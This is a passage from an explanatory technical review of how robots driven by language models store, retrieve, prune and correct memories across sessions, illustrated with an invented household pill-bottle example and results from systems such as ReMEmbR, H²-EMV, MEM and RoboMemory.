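# Memory Across Sessions in Robots Driven by Language Models: How It Is Stored, and How It Can Be Inspected and Undone

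## What a robot must store to remember between sessions

Some robots use a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, to work out what to do next. A person makes a request in ordinary words, the model turns it into a sequence of steps, and other software carries out each step as movement. The robot works in sessions, which are continuous periods of operation. When a session ends, the software clears all the information the model was working from. Cross-session memory is whatever the robot stores in one session and can use in a later one, such as where a household keeps its medicine or how to open a cupboard door that sticks.

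In a hypothetical household, a robot is tidying the kitchen at 9:10 on Monday when its camera picks up a pill bottle on the shelf beside the kettle. The session ends that evening. On Wednesday, while the robot is charging, the resident's daughter moves the bottle to a bedroom drawer. On Thursday, the resident asks for the pills. The robot's response depends on what it stored on Monday, in what form, and whether anything has corrected it since.

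### Planner and executor

The planner is the model that turns the request into steps. The executor is the lower-level policy or controller that turns one step into motion. It is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Engineers separate the planner from the executor mainly because a language model may take seconds to answer, and a gripper closing on a slippery bottle needs corrections much faster than that.

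*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, a system built for Astribot's S1 robots that divides stored information the same way. The slow layer holds user preferences, long-range plans, place names and task history. The software on the robot holds what changes quickly: sensor streams, maps, coordinate frames and the buffers of the movement policies. The slow layer sends structured requests for things the robot can do, never motor commands, and gets back short summaries of how they went.

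In the invented household, the planner might output "go to the kitchen and pick up the pill bottle from the shelf", and the executor would try to do that. The executor has no information about who takes the pills or when anyone last saw them. If the planner took the bottle's location from a three-day-old sighting, and the bottle has since moved to another room, even a good executor will drive to the wrong room.

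The planner loses Monday's sighting once the software clears its input, because a language model computes its output only from its trained weights and the text or images in its current input, and in ordinary use running the model doesn't change the weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory in language-model agents, describes the usual agent as one that receives a task, acts and then resets. The survey also points out that if every session starts blank, a safety check only has to establish that the current input is clean and the current actions are authorised. That is not enough for a robot with cross-session memory, because something it stored weeks ago can affect what it does today.

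### Where the information can live

A robot can store what it remembers in the language model's context window, in an external store or in the model's weights. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sort existing methods the same way, into in-context, external and parametric memory. The context window is the limited stretch of text and images that the model can take in at once. An external store is anything outside the model, such as a text file or a database, from which software copies selected items into the context window. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and storing something there means training the network further or editing them directly.

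Pink and colleagues rate the context window, the weights and external stores against what they want from a long-lasting memory of events. In their ratings, the context window meets nearly every requirement. It records an event after a single exposure, along with its details and circumstances, but its contents do not last between sessions. Weights last, but none of the training methods they list learns reliably from one exposure or keeps the circumstances in which the model learned something. External stores also last, but they say the common method of storing chunks of text and fetching similar ones tends to lose when and how each chunk came about. That criticism applies less to a robot whose software stamps every record with a time and a position.

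An external store is the obvious choice for the pill bottle, because the robot saw the bottle only once, which leaves very little to train on, and somebody may need to correct the entry on Thursday. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a robot can keep records and skills for later use without changing its model's parameters.

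### Events, facts and ways of doing things

Designers of these stores borrow their categories from psychology. The first two, episodic and semantic memory, come from a chapter Endel Tulving published in 1972. In that chapter, episodic memory is memory for personal events and their relations in time and space. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, and of how they relate. He added that the distinction was not at all original. Tulving recalled in a 1987 note that he had attended a conference in Pittsburgh in March 1971 where several speakers used the new term "semantic memory" while discussing how people understand language. He noticed that they were not talking about the kind of memory psychologists had been studying since the 1880s, and he wrote the chapter to distinguish the two.

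The third category, procedural memory, draws heavily on the case of H.M., a patient who had part of both temporal lobes removed at 27 to treat epilepsy. The review *Learning to remember* recounts that he could no longer form memories of new experiences but could still learn new skills, such as drawing from a mirror image. The psychologist Larry Squire accordingly distinguished declarative memory, which covers facts and events that a person can recollect, from non-declarative memory, which includes procedural memory. Non-declarative memory covers skills and habits, which show in performance, as *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* puts the distinction.

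ACT-R, a computer model of human thought associated with John Anderson, has a similar division. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), by Anderson, Byrne, Douglass and colleagues, describes a declarative memory module that places pieces of knowledge in buffers. A separate system of production rules, roughly "if the buffers contain this, do that", responds to the pattern in them, one rule at a time. Ding and colleagues trace today's agent memories back to ACT-R and a related architecture called Soar.

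In a robot, episodic memory stores particular events with their time and place. Semantic memory stores facts that are supposed to hold beyond the event they were learned from. Procedural memory stores ways to do things, as code, written guidelines, action sequences or trained weights. The invented sighting can go into any of the three. As an event, it reads "Monday, 9:10, kitchen: pill bottle on the shelf beside the kettle". As a fact, it becomes "the pill bottle's place is the kitchen shelf". As a procedure, it might be "to fetch the pills, drive to the kitchen, face the shelf, grasp the bottle, bring it to the resident".

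The evidence supports these three memories to different degrees. The event includes only what the camera recorded, assuming the robot identified the bottle correctly. The fact goes further, since one glimpse of a bottle on a shelf hardly establishes that the household keeps it there. The procedure relies on that fact and adds an untested grasp.

They also go out of date differently. When the daughter moves the bottle on Wednesday, the event stays true but the fact becomes false. The grasp in the procedure may still work, but the first two steps lead to the wrong room. Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction with a mug that has been moved. The old observation can stay in the history, but it no longer supports a claim about where the mug is now. They add that failing to see an object is not evidence that it has gone, because something may be blocking the view. The robot on its charger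 has no evidence that the bottle has moved, so its stored fact stays unchanged.

Human and robot memory are less alike than the shared vocabulary suggests. Robot builders use "episodic" in roughly its 1972 sense, which was based on the kind of information stored and which Tulving later moved away from. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, still describes the contents as what happened, where and when, but he treats as essential a self that re-experiences its own past and senses the passage of time in doing so. A database row with a timestamp records what, where and when, but it gives no reason to suppose that the robot has such a self. Tulving also dismissed the question of which system a particular human memory belongs to. For a robot, that question usually has a definite answer, which is the file or table that contains the record.

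Procedural memory also differs between people and robots. People acquire skills slowly and without conscious access to what they have learned, according to the review *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, and others can detect the learning only through a change in behaviour. A robot's written procedure can be stored in a single write, and anyone with access to the file can read it. Trained weights are closer to human skills. In *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction*, Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025) reserve the term procedural memory for something similar to those skills, the movement routines specific to a robot's own body. Engineers also apply the term to written guidelines for convenience.

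ACT-R and Soar were built to keep facts and rules separate. Ding and colleagues observe that agents built on language models use the same names for these two kinds of memory but don't enforce the separation, so a lesson about how to do something can overwrite a fact.

### Writing to the store and reading from it

Whatever its type, a memory needs a way in and a way out. Two short equations cover both:

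M_t = U(M_(t−1), s_t)

r_t = R(M_t, q_t)

M_t is the content of the store after update number t, and M_(t−1) is its content before that update. The new experience, s_t, might be a description of a camera image, the outcome of a grasp, or a sentence from the resident. The update rule U combines M_(t−1) with s_t. It may add a line, overwrite one, merge several, delete some, or leave the store unchanged. In the second equation, q_t is a query, such as "where are the pills?", and R is the retrieval rule that selects from the store. The selected part, r_t, goes into the planner's context window. Memory is cross-session when M survives the clearing of that window, so that the robot starts Tuesday with Monday's last version of the store.

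The planner works only from r_t, not from the whole of M_t, which allows several kinds of failure. U may never have stored the sighting, or R may fail to select it. Even if both work as designed, the item may be out of date. On Wednesday no s_t reaches the robot, so U has nothing to process, and the store contains the same information on Thursday as it did on Monday.

Many retrieval rules rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image, and training arranges matters so that similar contents receive similar numbers. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers; two are enough to show the arithmetic. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows from the origin:

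cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂²)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The length of the arrows makes no difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query "where are the pills?" has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5. Monday's record of the bottle on the kitchen shelf has (5, 12), of length 13. Suppose also that the robot has since glimpsed the bottle in the open bedroom drawer and stored a second record with (4, 3), again of length 5. A third record, about a wet floor in the hall, has (4, −3). The similarities come out as follows:

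- kitchen shelf: (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13) = 63/65 ≈ 0.97
- bedroom drawer: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- wet floor: (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0

The method correctly discards the wet floor, but it ranks the outdated record first by a small margin. The formula does not account for when a record was made or whether it is true, so a store that relies on similarity alone needs another way to prefer the newer sighting.

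A knowledge graph stores facts as named things, called vertices, joined by named relations, called edges: *pill bottle* – is on → *kitchen shelf*, and *kitchen shelf* – is in → *kitchen*. Software can follow these edges to work out that the bottle is in the kitchen, although no single entry records this. Pink and colleagues note that graphs make explicit the relations between items that a collection of embeddings leaves out. Scheibl and colleagues describe the knowledge graph as a common form for semantic memory in robots. Its weakness is that each edge is stored as a current fact, so the graph's accuracy depends on the rule that replaces an edge when the bottle moves.

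### Memory within one task and across many weeks

Much of what roboticists call memory does not outlast the current task. A strong recent example is *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, which gives the company's π0.6 VLA two kinds of memory. A video encoder compresses recent camera frames, up to 54 seconds' worth in the experiments, so that a robot that has just failed to grasp a chopstick can adjust the height of its next attempt. The system keeps a running summary of anything older in plain text.

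The summary follows the update equation directly. At each step, a high-level policy receives the goal, the current observation and the existing summary, and outputs the next instruction for the low-level policy and a new summary. For example, if the summary is "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter" and the robot then picks up a bowl, the policy adds a clause about the bowl. Here U is a trained network. To make its training data, the researchers gave a language model the list of subtasks in a recorded episode, marked with which had succeeded, and asked it to summarise only what still mattered for the rest of the job. The system needs almost no retrieval, because the whole summary is short enough to include in the policy's input at every step.

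With this memory, the robot could handle tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen or fetching everything for a recipe. The recipe trials used kitchens outside the training data, with ten runs per policy and recipe. Removing either the video or the text worsened performance. In a separate test, an object was placed in one of four drawers. Without memory, π0.6 had to guess which one, and it succeeded about a quarter of the time.

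Storing more history can make a robot perform worse. A version that strung together all past instructions did markedly worse than the one with a compressed summary. Human demonstrators usually succeed on the first try, so the training data rarely contained the same instruction several times in a row. A struggling robot, however, repeats "pick up bowl" until it works, filling its memory with text unlike anything it was trained on. The compressed summary does not change until the bowl is in the gripper.

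All of this happens within a single episode. Torne and colleagues leave memory that spans weeks, months or years of deployment to future work. In the invented household, their method could help the robot keep track of the bottle while tidying on Monday, but nothing in the design they describe would carry the summary over to Thursday.

Robots were improving from weeks of stored experience well before language models planned for them. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) put wheeled robots into an office building and a large care home for four deployments. The robots ran for a total of 104 days over 43 continuous runs and covered 116 km. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

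Each time a robot travelled one stretch of its route map, the software logged how long the trip took and whether it succeeded. It used those logs to estimate the chance of success for each stretch at each time of day, and planned later routes to avoid places where the robot tended to get stuck. The care-home robot recorded where and when people touched its information screen, then scheduled more time where use seemed likely, while still visiting places it was uncertain about to learn more. Successful interactions per day rose over the deployment, but Hawes and colleagues note that they had no control group. The evidence is firmer for the office robot, which learned typical walking patterns and tried to recognise which one a person was following from the first fifth of the path. On the same test week, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) rose from 0.29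 after one week of data to 0.53 after five.

Robots have reason to keep records over weeks whether or not they use a language model, but the planner affects what form the records must take. The STRANDS software turned its logs into probabilities for a route planner and a scheduler, whereas records for a language model must be text or images that fit into its context window.

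## Episodic stores: recording what happened

The simplest episodic store is a log. The robot records what it sees, with the time and its position, and searches the entries when someone asks a question. *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Nvidia. As the robot drives, a vision-language model writes a caption for each three-second segment of video. A second network computes an embedding of the caption, and the software saves the embedding with the position and time as one database entry.

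To answer a question, a language model can search the entries by text, position or clock time. It reads the results and either answers or searches again, for up to three rounds. For a "where" question, it outputs coordinates, which the navigation software can use as a destination. The test set had 210 questions about a robot's drives around a university campus. On the longest clips, the system got 61% right with three rounds of searching and 50% with one. Captioning twelve seconds at a time instead of three cut the score to 38%.

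Anwar and colleagues also drove a real robot around a large office for 25 minutes and then tested it with requests. It led the user to the right cafeteria shelf when asked for chips, and to a lobby with tall windows when asked for somewhere with a nice view. When asked for the soda machine, it went to a water fountain, which the captioning model had described as a "silver machine". The database held no picture of the fountain, so the language model could not detect the mistake.

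Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, compared stored captions with stored camera frames on 53 tasks in four simulated buildings. A robot first takes a scripted tour without any hint of what people will want later. A language model with an empty context window then answers questions and plans actions from the stored record alone. With the main model they tested, frames led to more successes than generated captions and took up less storage. A caption such as "several mugs on the counter" leaves out the colour needed when a user later asks for the orange one. Adding a scene graph, which lists objects and their relative positions, to the frames gave the best overall score with every model.

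### Why a log needs pruning

One caption every three seconds makes 1,200 entries an hour. A household robot running fourteen hours a day would add 16,800 a day, or about six million a year. Databases can search that many quickly. *RAVEN* (2026), a more recent navigation system, still stores an entry for every observed frame, and its search time grows more slowly than the number of entries. But most of the household robot's entries would describe the same few rooms, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that such repetition would dilute useful information over time. In the invented household, a search for "pills" might return ten nearly identical captions of the kitchen shelf and miss the only caption of the bedroom drawer.

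Discarding entries also causes problems, and these are worse for a robot than for other software. As Wang and colleagues point out, a coding assistant that forgets something can usually reread the file. A robot may have to drive between rooms and open cupboards to find an object again, and if somebody has moved it in the meantime, searching will not show where it used to be.

One response is to store less in the first place. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, keep only the moments that surprise a statistical model of the recent past. A video network summarises the latest 64 frames as a list of 1,024 numbers, and the software tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over the previous 64 lists. The surprise score of a new list z is the average distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

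s = (1/D) Σ |z_d − μ_d| / σ_d

Here D is 1,024, and the sum runs over all the numbers in the list. If the list had only two numbers, one three standard deviations off and the other one standard deviation off, the score would be 2. The robot saves an eight-frame clip whenever the score peaks above a threshold. It saved 1.28 clips a minute on average, which amounted to 1.7% of all frames.

Gorlo and colleagues added these clips to an existing memory that mapped the robot's surroundings, which raised accuracy on questions about long drives from 71.1% to 79.6%. The same number of clips taken at fixed intervals or at random gave 76.1%, so choosing clips by surprise accounted for 3.5 points of the 8.5-point gain. However, selecting by surprise can miss useful things, such as a pill bottle in its usual place, which would hardly change the surprise score even if someone needed it later. The robot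 would have to rely on the underlying map to find it.

### A tree of summaries

The other response is to store everything at first, then condense it and throw the details away. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, laid the groundwork with a system called H-EMV. It arranges a robot's past as a tree:

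- Level 0 has the raw data of one moment, such as camera images, joint positions and speech.
- Level 1 has a scene graph of that moment.
- Level 2 groups moments into events, such as grasping a cup.
- Level 3 groups events under the goal that the robot was pursuing.
- From level 4 up, a language model groups and summarises whatever lies below, until a single node covers the whole history.

When a question arrives, a language model at first sees only the summary at the top. It opens the branches that look relevant, closes the others, and can call a vision model on the images at the bottom.

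On simulated household histories of 100 episodes, covering nearly two months, H-EMV answered 34% of questions correctly. An adapted version of ReMEmbR answered 5% correctly, because it tended to retrieve single actions, such as picking up a mug, when the question was about making breakfast. The comparison depends heavily on the questions. On ReMEmbR's own test set, which asks about small details, H-EMV answered 32% of the descriptive questions correctly, compared with the roughly 60% Anwar and colleagues had reported.

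H-EMV built its tree once the recording was complete. Its successor, H²-EMV, builds and prunes the tree while the robot works. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues developed H²-EMV at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and ran it on their humanoid robot ARMAR-7 (*Learning to Forget*, 2026).

For each new item, a language model receives the most recent groups and their summaries. It either adds the item to a group or starts a new one, and rewrites the summary of any group it changes. The software then repeats the process one level up and stops when nothing changes. In one example, the latest group recorded that the robot had opened the microwave, put a potato inside, closed the door and switched the microwave on. The new item was switching it off. The model merged them into "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave".

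Language models are better at grouping items by meaning than by time. If a robot is off all night and stands in the same spot the next morning, a model may treat the evening and the morning as one activity. A separate clustering step therefore keeps items apart when there is a long gap between them. Mistakes at the lowest level are harder to contain, because if the vision software misidentifies an object, the wrong name can end up in every summary above it.

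### How a sighting expires

Every node receives an expiry time when the software creates it:

τ = t_end + Δt · γ

Here t_end is the time when the events in the node ended, and Δt is a base lifetime for the node's level, for example 15 minutes for a raw observation and one day for a goal. The factor γ is 1 up to level 3 and doubles with each level above that, so broad summaries outlast details.

If the base lifetime is one day from level 3 upwards, the invented pill-bottle sighting would then expire as follows. The table omits levels 1 and 2.

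| Level | Invented node | Default lifetime | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Camera frame, Monday 9:10: pill bottle beside the kettle | 15 minutes | Monday 9:25 |
| 3 | "I tidied the kitchen", ended 9:40 | 1 day | Tuesday 9:40 |
| 4 | "I did housework all morning", ended 12:00 | 2 days | Wednesday 12:00 |
| 5 | "On Monday I did housework and watered the plants", ended 20:00 | 4 days | Friday 20:00 |

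By Thursday the only survivor is a sentence about housework.

When a node expires, a language model receives the node, its parent for context and a list of rules about what matters to the user, and returns a relevance score α. The software then moves the expiry time to τ + α · Δt, and the robot forgets the node if that time is still in the past. Under the prompt, the model should return 0 unless a rule applies or the item is particularly important, and it can return "inf" to keep an item permanently. A parent never expires before its children, so one protected frame keeps every node above it in its branch.

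The formula multiplies the score by the base lifetime of the node's level, so a score of 4 gives a goal four more days but a camera frame only one more hour. If the invented robot is busy all Monday and its first check runs at 2:00 the next morning, the frame from 9:10 is more than sixteen hours overdue, and only a score of 67 or higher would save it. The example prompt that Bärmann and colleagues print specifies higher whole numbers for keeping an item longer, but it doesn't give the unit.

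A forgotten node leaves a placeholder with its time span and the first line of its summary. The software hides that line from the model that answers questions but shows it to the model that writes summaries. Forgetting therefore does not fully erase a detail, so it would not satisfy a resident who asked for a deletion. But the placeholder lets the robot distinguish "I no longer have details of Monday morning" from "I never saw any pills".

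### Rules learned from complaints

Nobody can list in advance everything a household will care about, so H²-EMV learns its rules from conversation. If the resident asks about the pills on Thursday and the details are gone, she can tell the robot that it should have remembered them. A language model then rewrites the list of rules by adding, merging or removing entries. The rules affect both the relevance check and how summaries are written. They cannot recover Monday's frame, but they may lead the robot to keep similar frames in future.

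The ARMAR-7 tests produced a rule that the robot should retain the exact time when it sees the medicine. The model had merged this rule into one sentence with a request to fetch a red plate from the dishwasher. The rule doesn't mention the medicine's place. A node kept under it still contains the scene graph, which includes the place, but a summary written under it could easily keep "9:10" and drop "kitchen shelf".

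The rules are plain sentences, so a person can read and correct them. But a language model rewrites the list after each complaint, and Bärmann and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent rules or accidentally delete good ones.

### What forgetting gains and costs

Bärmann and colleagues tested whether the robot learns what to keep by asking two questions about an object or action that occurs at least twice in a history, far apart. They asked the first question after the default lifetime of the details had run out. Whatever the answer, they then gave the system feedback of the form "You should always remember X". They asked the second question after the last occurrence, again waiting long enough for the details to expire.

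The evaluation used simulated household recordings, joined into histories of 5 or 25 episodes, and 20.5 hours of recordings from the ARMAR-7 robot, made into five histories with ten pairs of questions each. The three comparison systems keep all their memories. One builds the same kind of tree live. Another, the older H-EMV, builds its tree when the question arrives. The third skips the higher summaries and searches a flat list of goals. Language models process text as tokens, which are word fragments.

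| Test and system | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 2 | Nodes in final tree | Tokens for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulated, 5 episodes* | | | | |
| H²-EMV | 20% | 34% | 52 | 9,400 |
| Live tree, no forgetting | 48% | 28% | 132 | 9,100 |
| H-EMV, no forgetting | 58% | 44% | 95 | 14,600 |
| Flat list, no forgetting | 54% | 58% | – | 9,800 |
| *Simulated, 25 episodes* | | | | |
| H²-EMV | 14% | 20% | 265 | 10,200 |
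| Live tree, no forgetting | 26% | 22% | 918 | 11,100 |
| H-EMV, no forgetting | 42% | 22% | 622 | 21,000 |
| Flat list, no forgetting | 70% | 72% | – | 37,000 |
| *ARMAR-7 recordings* | | | | |
| H²-EMV | 12% | 20% | 232 | 13,900 |
| Live tree, no forgetting | 36% | 22% | 460 | 9,700 |
| H-EMV, no forgetting | 32% | 44% | 259 | 18,600 |

Bärmann and colleagues summarise the results as maintaining accuracy with 45% less memory and 35% less computation at question time, and a 70% gain in accuracy in the second round. Those numbers match the results on the short simulated histories, where the memory and computation savings are relative to H-EMV and the 70% gain is a rise from 20% to 34% correct. On the robot recordings, H²-EMV's tree was about a tenth smaller than H-EMV's, and answering took a quarter fewer tokens. Compared with the live tree that forgets nothing, H²-EMV had half the nodes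 but used over 40% more tokens for answering.

Bärmann and colleagues report that in the first round, the forgetting systems reached roughly half the accuracy of the live tree that forgets nothing, and H²-EMV only a third on the robot recordings. The test disadvantages forgetting because every first question concerns something past its default lifetime. It also favors the learning, because the feedback always identifies something that will come up again.

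By the second round, H²-EMV had overtaken the live tree that does not forget in the short simulated histories and come close to it in the other two tests. This was partly because the other system got worse, since a larger tree has more wrong branches to open. On the robot recordings, H²-EMV's accuracy rose from 12% to 20%, or from six correct answers out of 50 to ten. More encouragingly, its count of answers that were at least partly correct doubled from 12 to 24, while the other system's fell from 28 to 18.

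The rule learning seems to help, since accuracy in the short histories fell from 20% to 14% without it. But even with it, H²-EMV had discarded all the low-level details of the event by the second question in 64% of cases in the short histories and 80% in the long ones. Some of the correct answers must therefore have come from better summaries.

The flat list in the table kept everything and had no higher-level summaries, yet in the longer simulated histories it answered correctly more than three times as often as H²-EMV. Bärmann and colleagues reply that its token use grows sharply as the history gets longer. In the earlier H-EMV tests with 100 episodes, a similar flat version used 249,000 tokens per question and got 21% right, while the full tree under the same conditions used 5,600 and got 25% right. The argument for summaries and forgetting therefore rests mainly on histories longer than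 the ones in which they tested forgetting, though a robot in daily use would reach that length within months.

Forgetting also takes computation. On the robot recordings, the relevance checks used about 3.35 million tokens, far more than the answers did. H²-EMV therefore uses more computation in total than the simpler systems, but its advantage is that the robot can run these checks at night, when nobody is waiting.

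### Several weeks on a real robot

Bärmann and colleagues then ran H²-EMV live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. The robot's own computer recorded scenes and answered questions, and a server on the university network maintained the tree. An event took 47 seconds on average to enter the tree, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. The longest delay was 7.2 minutes, during a burst of activity that changed several levels at once. The robot answered questions without waiting for these updates, because it always used the latest finished version of the tree. It may therefore be unable to answer a question about what it did a minute ago.

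This deployment was judged by example, and no accuracy score was reported for it. In one exchange, a user told the robot that it should have remembered whom it had met, and it later gave the name, room and date of a meeting. In another, the robot said it had not reached the fridge and, when asked why, claimed it had never tried. When the user asked both questions together, it said it had aborted the trip for reasons missing from its records. Each question starts a new search of the tree, and nothing keeps the answers consistent.

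In the tests on recordings, most of H²-EMV's failures were retrieval errors, in which the tree contained the answer but the model opened the wrong branch. Retrieval errors had also caused 19 of H-EMV's 20 flawed answers on ARMAR-7 recordings. A typical mistake was to find an occasion when the robot had grasped the milk, but not the last one. The same mistake would be serious for the pill bottle, since only the latest sighting helps the robot fetch it.

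### Ranking old memories, and how people react

A store can also favour recent entries without deleting anything. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, do this for Kim, a humanoid robot head that holds conversations. Kim's software ranks each memory by

R = 50 · similarity + S

S = [3 · max(0, 1 − 0.1a) + 2 · ln(1 + N) + 1.5 · max(0, 1 − 0.05b)] · E

The variable a is the memory's age in days, b is the number of days since its last retrieval, and N is the number of times the software has retrieved it. E rises from 1 to about 1.7 as the emotion in the conversation gets stronger.

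This can fix the earlier example, in which similarity alone ranked the outdated kitchen shelf (0.97) just above the bedroom drawer (0.96). If it is Thursday, the shelf record is three days old, the drawer record is new, and the robot has retrieved neither before, then with b equal to a and E at 1, the shelf scores 51.9 and the drawer 52.5, so the newer sighting ranks first. If the robot had already retrieved the shelf record once, on Tuesday, that record would score 53.3 and rank first again. A bonus for frequent use helps a robot remember a favourite dish, but makes it harder to find an object that has moved.

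Aschenbrenner and colleagues studied how people feel about a robot that remembers them, but did not test the formula over time. Participants first gave their names and five preferences, such as a comfort food and a disliked kind of music, which the researchers entered into Kim's database by hand. A week later, 43 people, mostly students, each watched two videos in random order. Kim responded to the same six prompts in both. For instance, it suggested ordering pizza in one video, and ramen in the other because the participant had named it as a comfort food.

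Participants rated Kim on a scale from 1 to 7. Perceived sociability, the average of the ratings for warm, likeable, trustworthy and friendly, rose from 3.77 without memory to 4.40 with it, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.60, p < .001) that came mostly from trustworthiness and warmth. Perceived disturbance, which covers creepy, scary, uncanny and weird, was 4.22 without memory and 4.23 with it, so Kim was slightly unsettling either way. Overall, 27 participants preferred the version with memory and 16 the one without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .093).

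The sociability result is believable for the situation tested, in which participants watched a robot mention something they had told the researchers a week earlier. Aschenbrenner and colleagues say that any method of inserting personal details might have worked as well. The disturbance result is harder to extend to a home, because nobody in the study talked to Kim live and all the details were harmless ones that participants had volunteered. A robot that mentions when it last saw someone's medicine is using its own observations, which concern that person's health. Kim's database contained no such observations. Aschenbrenner and colleagues describe its contents as semantic profiles in an episodic framework, since "her comfort food is ramen" is a fact about a person rather than a record of an event.

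## Semantic stores: facts, maps and knowledge graphs

A fact such as "Her comfort food is ramen" has no date attached. Facts can become false, so a semantic store needs a rule for replacing outdated ones. Robots need that rule more often than chat assistants do, because many of a robot's facts are about where things are, and people move things while the robot is elsewhere.

Robot software often records a single sighting, such as "cup on table", as a current fact about the world. The systems described below differ mainly in what they do when a later sighting conflicts with the stored fact.

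### Updating a graph one neighbourhood at a time

*RoboMemory* (Lei, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot memory with four parts, one of which is a knowledge graph of objects and places. The graph has no coordinates, because Lei and colleagues think a planner can do without exact distances. They also reject the tree-shaped graphs of many earlier systems, in which every object has a single parent, because a tree cannot express relations such as "left of". But trees are easy to correct, since giving an object a new parent removes the old one. In a general graph, "cup on table" and "cup in drawer" can both be present, and the software has to find the contradiction.

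A vision-language model could reread the whole graph after every action, but this would be slow, and such models reason poorly over long lists of relations. RoboMemory therefore updates one part of the graph at a time. Suppose that on Thursday the invented robot sees the pill bottle in the open bedroom drawer, while its graph still has the bottle on the kitchen shelf. The update has four steps:

1. Retrieve the nearby subgraph. A model looks at the camera image and writes four or five short queries, such as "pill bottle". For each query, the software finds the three vertices with the most similar names, then adds every vertex within two edges of them. This brings in *pill bottle*, *kitchen shelf* and *kitchen*.
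2. Add the new relations. Another model extracts relations from a written summary of the latest step, here *pill bottle* – is in → *bedroom drawer*. For the moment, the graph has the bottle in both places.
3. Resolve conflicts. The software cuts out the retrieved and new vertices, with all the edges among them, and passes this piece to a model together with the new relations. The model adds, changes or deletes edges. It should delete *pill bottle* – is on → *kitchen shelf*.
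4. Merge and prune. The corrected piece replaces the old one, and the software removes any vertex that has no edges left.

The model can delete an edge only if the piece of the graph it receives contains both ends of that edge. If the robot was looking for a hairbrush, its queries might all be about hairbrushes and drawers. The piece would then include the bottle, because the robot had just seen it, but not the kitchen shelf. The old edge would remain, and the graph would place the bottle in two rooms until a later update happened to retrieve both edges. Lei and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Their algorithm also has no step to check whether the bottle in the drawer is the one from the shelf.

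Although the graph clearly helped in simulated household tasks, Lei and colleagues class it as short-term memory for the current task. The same four steps could maintain a graph for many weeks, but their experiments do not show how accurate it would stay.

### How much of the graph an update touches

In an appendix, Lei and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the retrieved piece. If no vertex has more than D outgoing edges, and the search goes K edges out from M starting vertices, it reaches at most

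M · (1 + D + D² + … + D^K)

vertices. With one starting vertex, five edges per vertex and two steps, this comes to 1 + 5 + 25 = 31. If edges had no direction and each vertex had at most five neighbours, the limit would be 26. Each neighbour of the starting vertex would use one of its five links to connect back to it, leaving four new ones, and 1 + 5 + 5 × 4 = 26. RoboMemory's edges do have a direction, so 31 is the figure that applies.

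In practice the search starts from more than one vertex. Five queries with three vertices each give up to 15 starting points, which raises the limit to 465, quite possibly more than the whole graph of a small flat. The limit also depends on D staying small as the graph grows. In a second theorem, Lei and colleagues let D grow in proportion to the number of vertices. The formula then soon exceeds that number, so it no longer rules out an update that touches the entire graph.

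The direction of the edges also matters because the proof assumes that the search follows them only forwards. An edge from the bottle to the shelf lets a search that starts at the bottle find the shelf, but not the reverse. If the software works as the proof assumes, a robot facing an empty kitchen shelf would not retrieve the bottle's outdated edge unless one of its queries led to the bottle.

The measured results are better than the worst case. Over the first 20 steps of simulated tasks, each update retrieved about ten edges, and their share of the graph fell from 76% to 28% as the graph grew. That implies a final graph of about 36 edges, far fewer than a robot would collect in a month in a home.

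### Facts written as sentences

Some facts, such as "the resident takes her pills after breakfast", do not fit easily into a graph of places. RoboMemory stores these as sentences in a database, each with an embedding, using a method adapted from Mem0, a memory system for language-model agents. When the robot finishes part of a task or comes across something important, a model writes candidate sentences. The software retrieves up to ten of the most similar existing sentences, and a second model decides what to do.

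Suppose the database already contains the invented sentence "The pill bottle is on the kitchen shelf". The model has four options:

| New sentence (invented) | Suitable choice | What the store then contains |
|---|---|---|
| "The pill bottle is in the bedroom drawer." | Update | One sentence, naming the drawer |
| "There is a second pill bottle in the bathroom." | Add | Both sentences |
| "The resident threw the pill bottle away." | Remove | No sentence about the bottle |
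| "The pills are on the shelf in the kitchen." | Ignore | The original sentence |

The model should update the stored sentence if there is one bottle and add a new sentence if there are two, but a sentence such as "there is a pill bottle in the bedroom drawer" doesn't show which is the case. The model compares sentences with other sentences, so a new one based on a misidentified object can replace a correct one.

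In one of the paper's real-robot tests, after the robot failed to find a banana, the store recorded as a "fact" that the robot should stop returning to places that did not contain the object. This is procedural advice, and Ding and colleagues warn that storing it there could overwrite a fact.

### A graph of one person's habits

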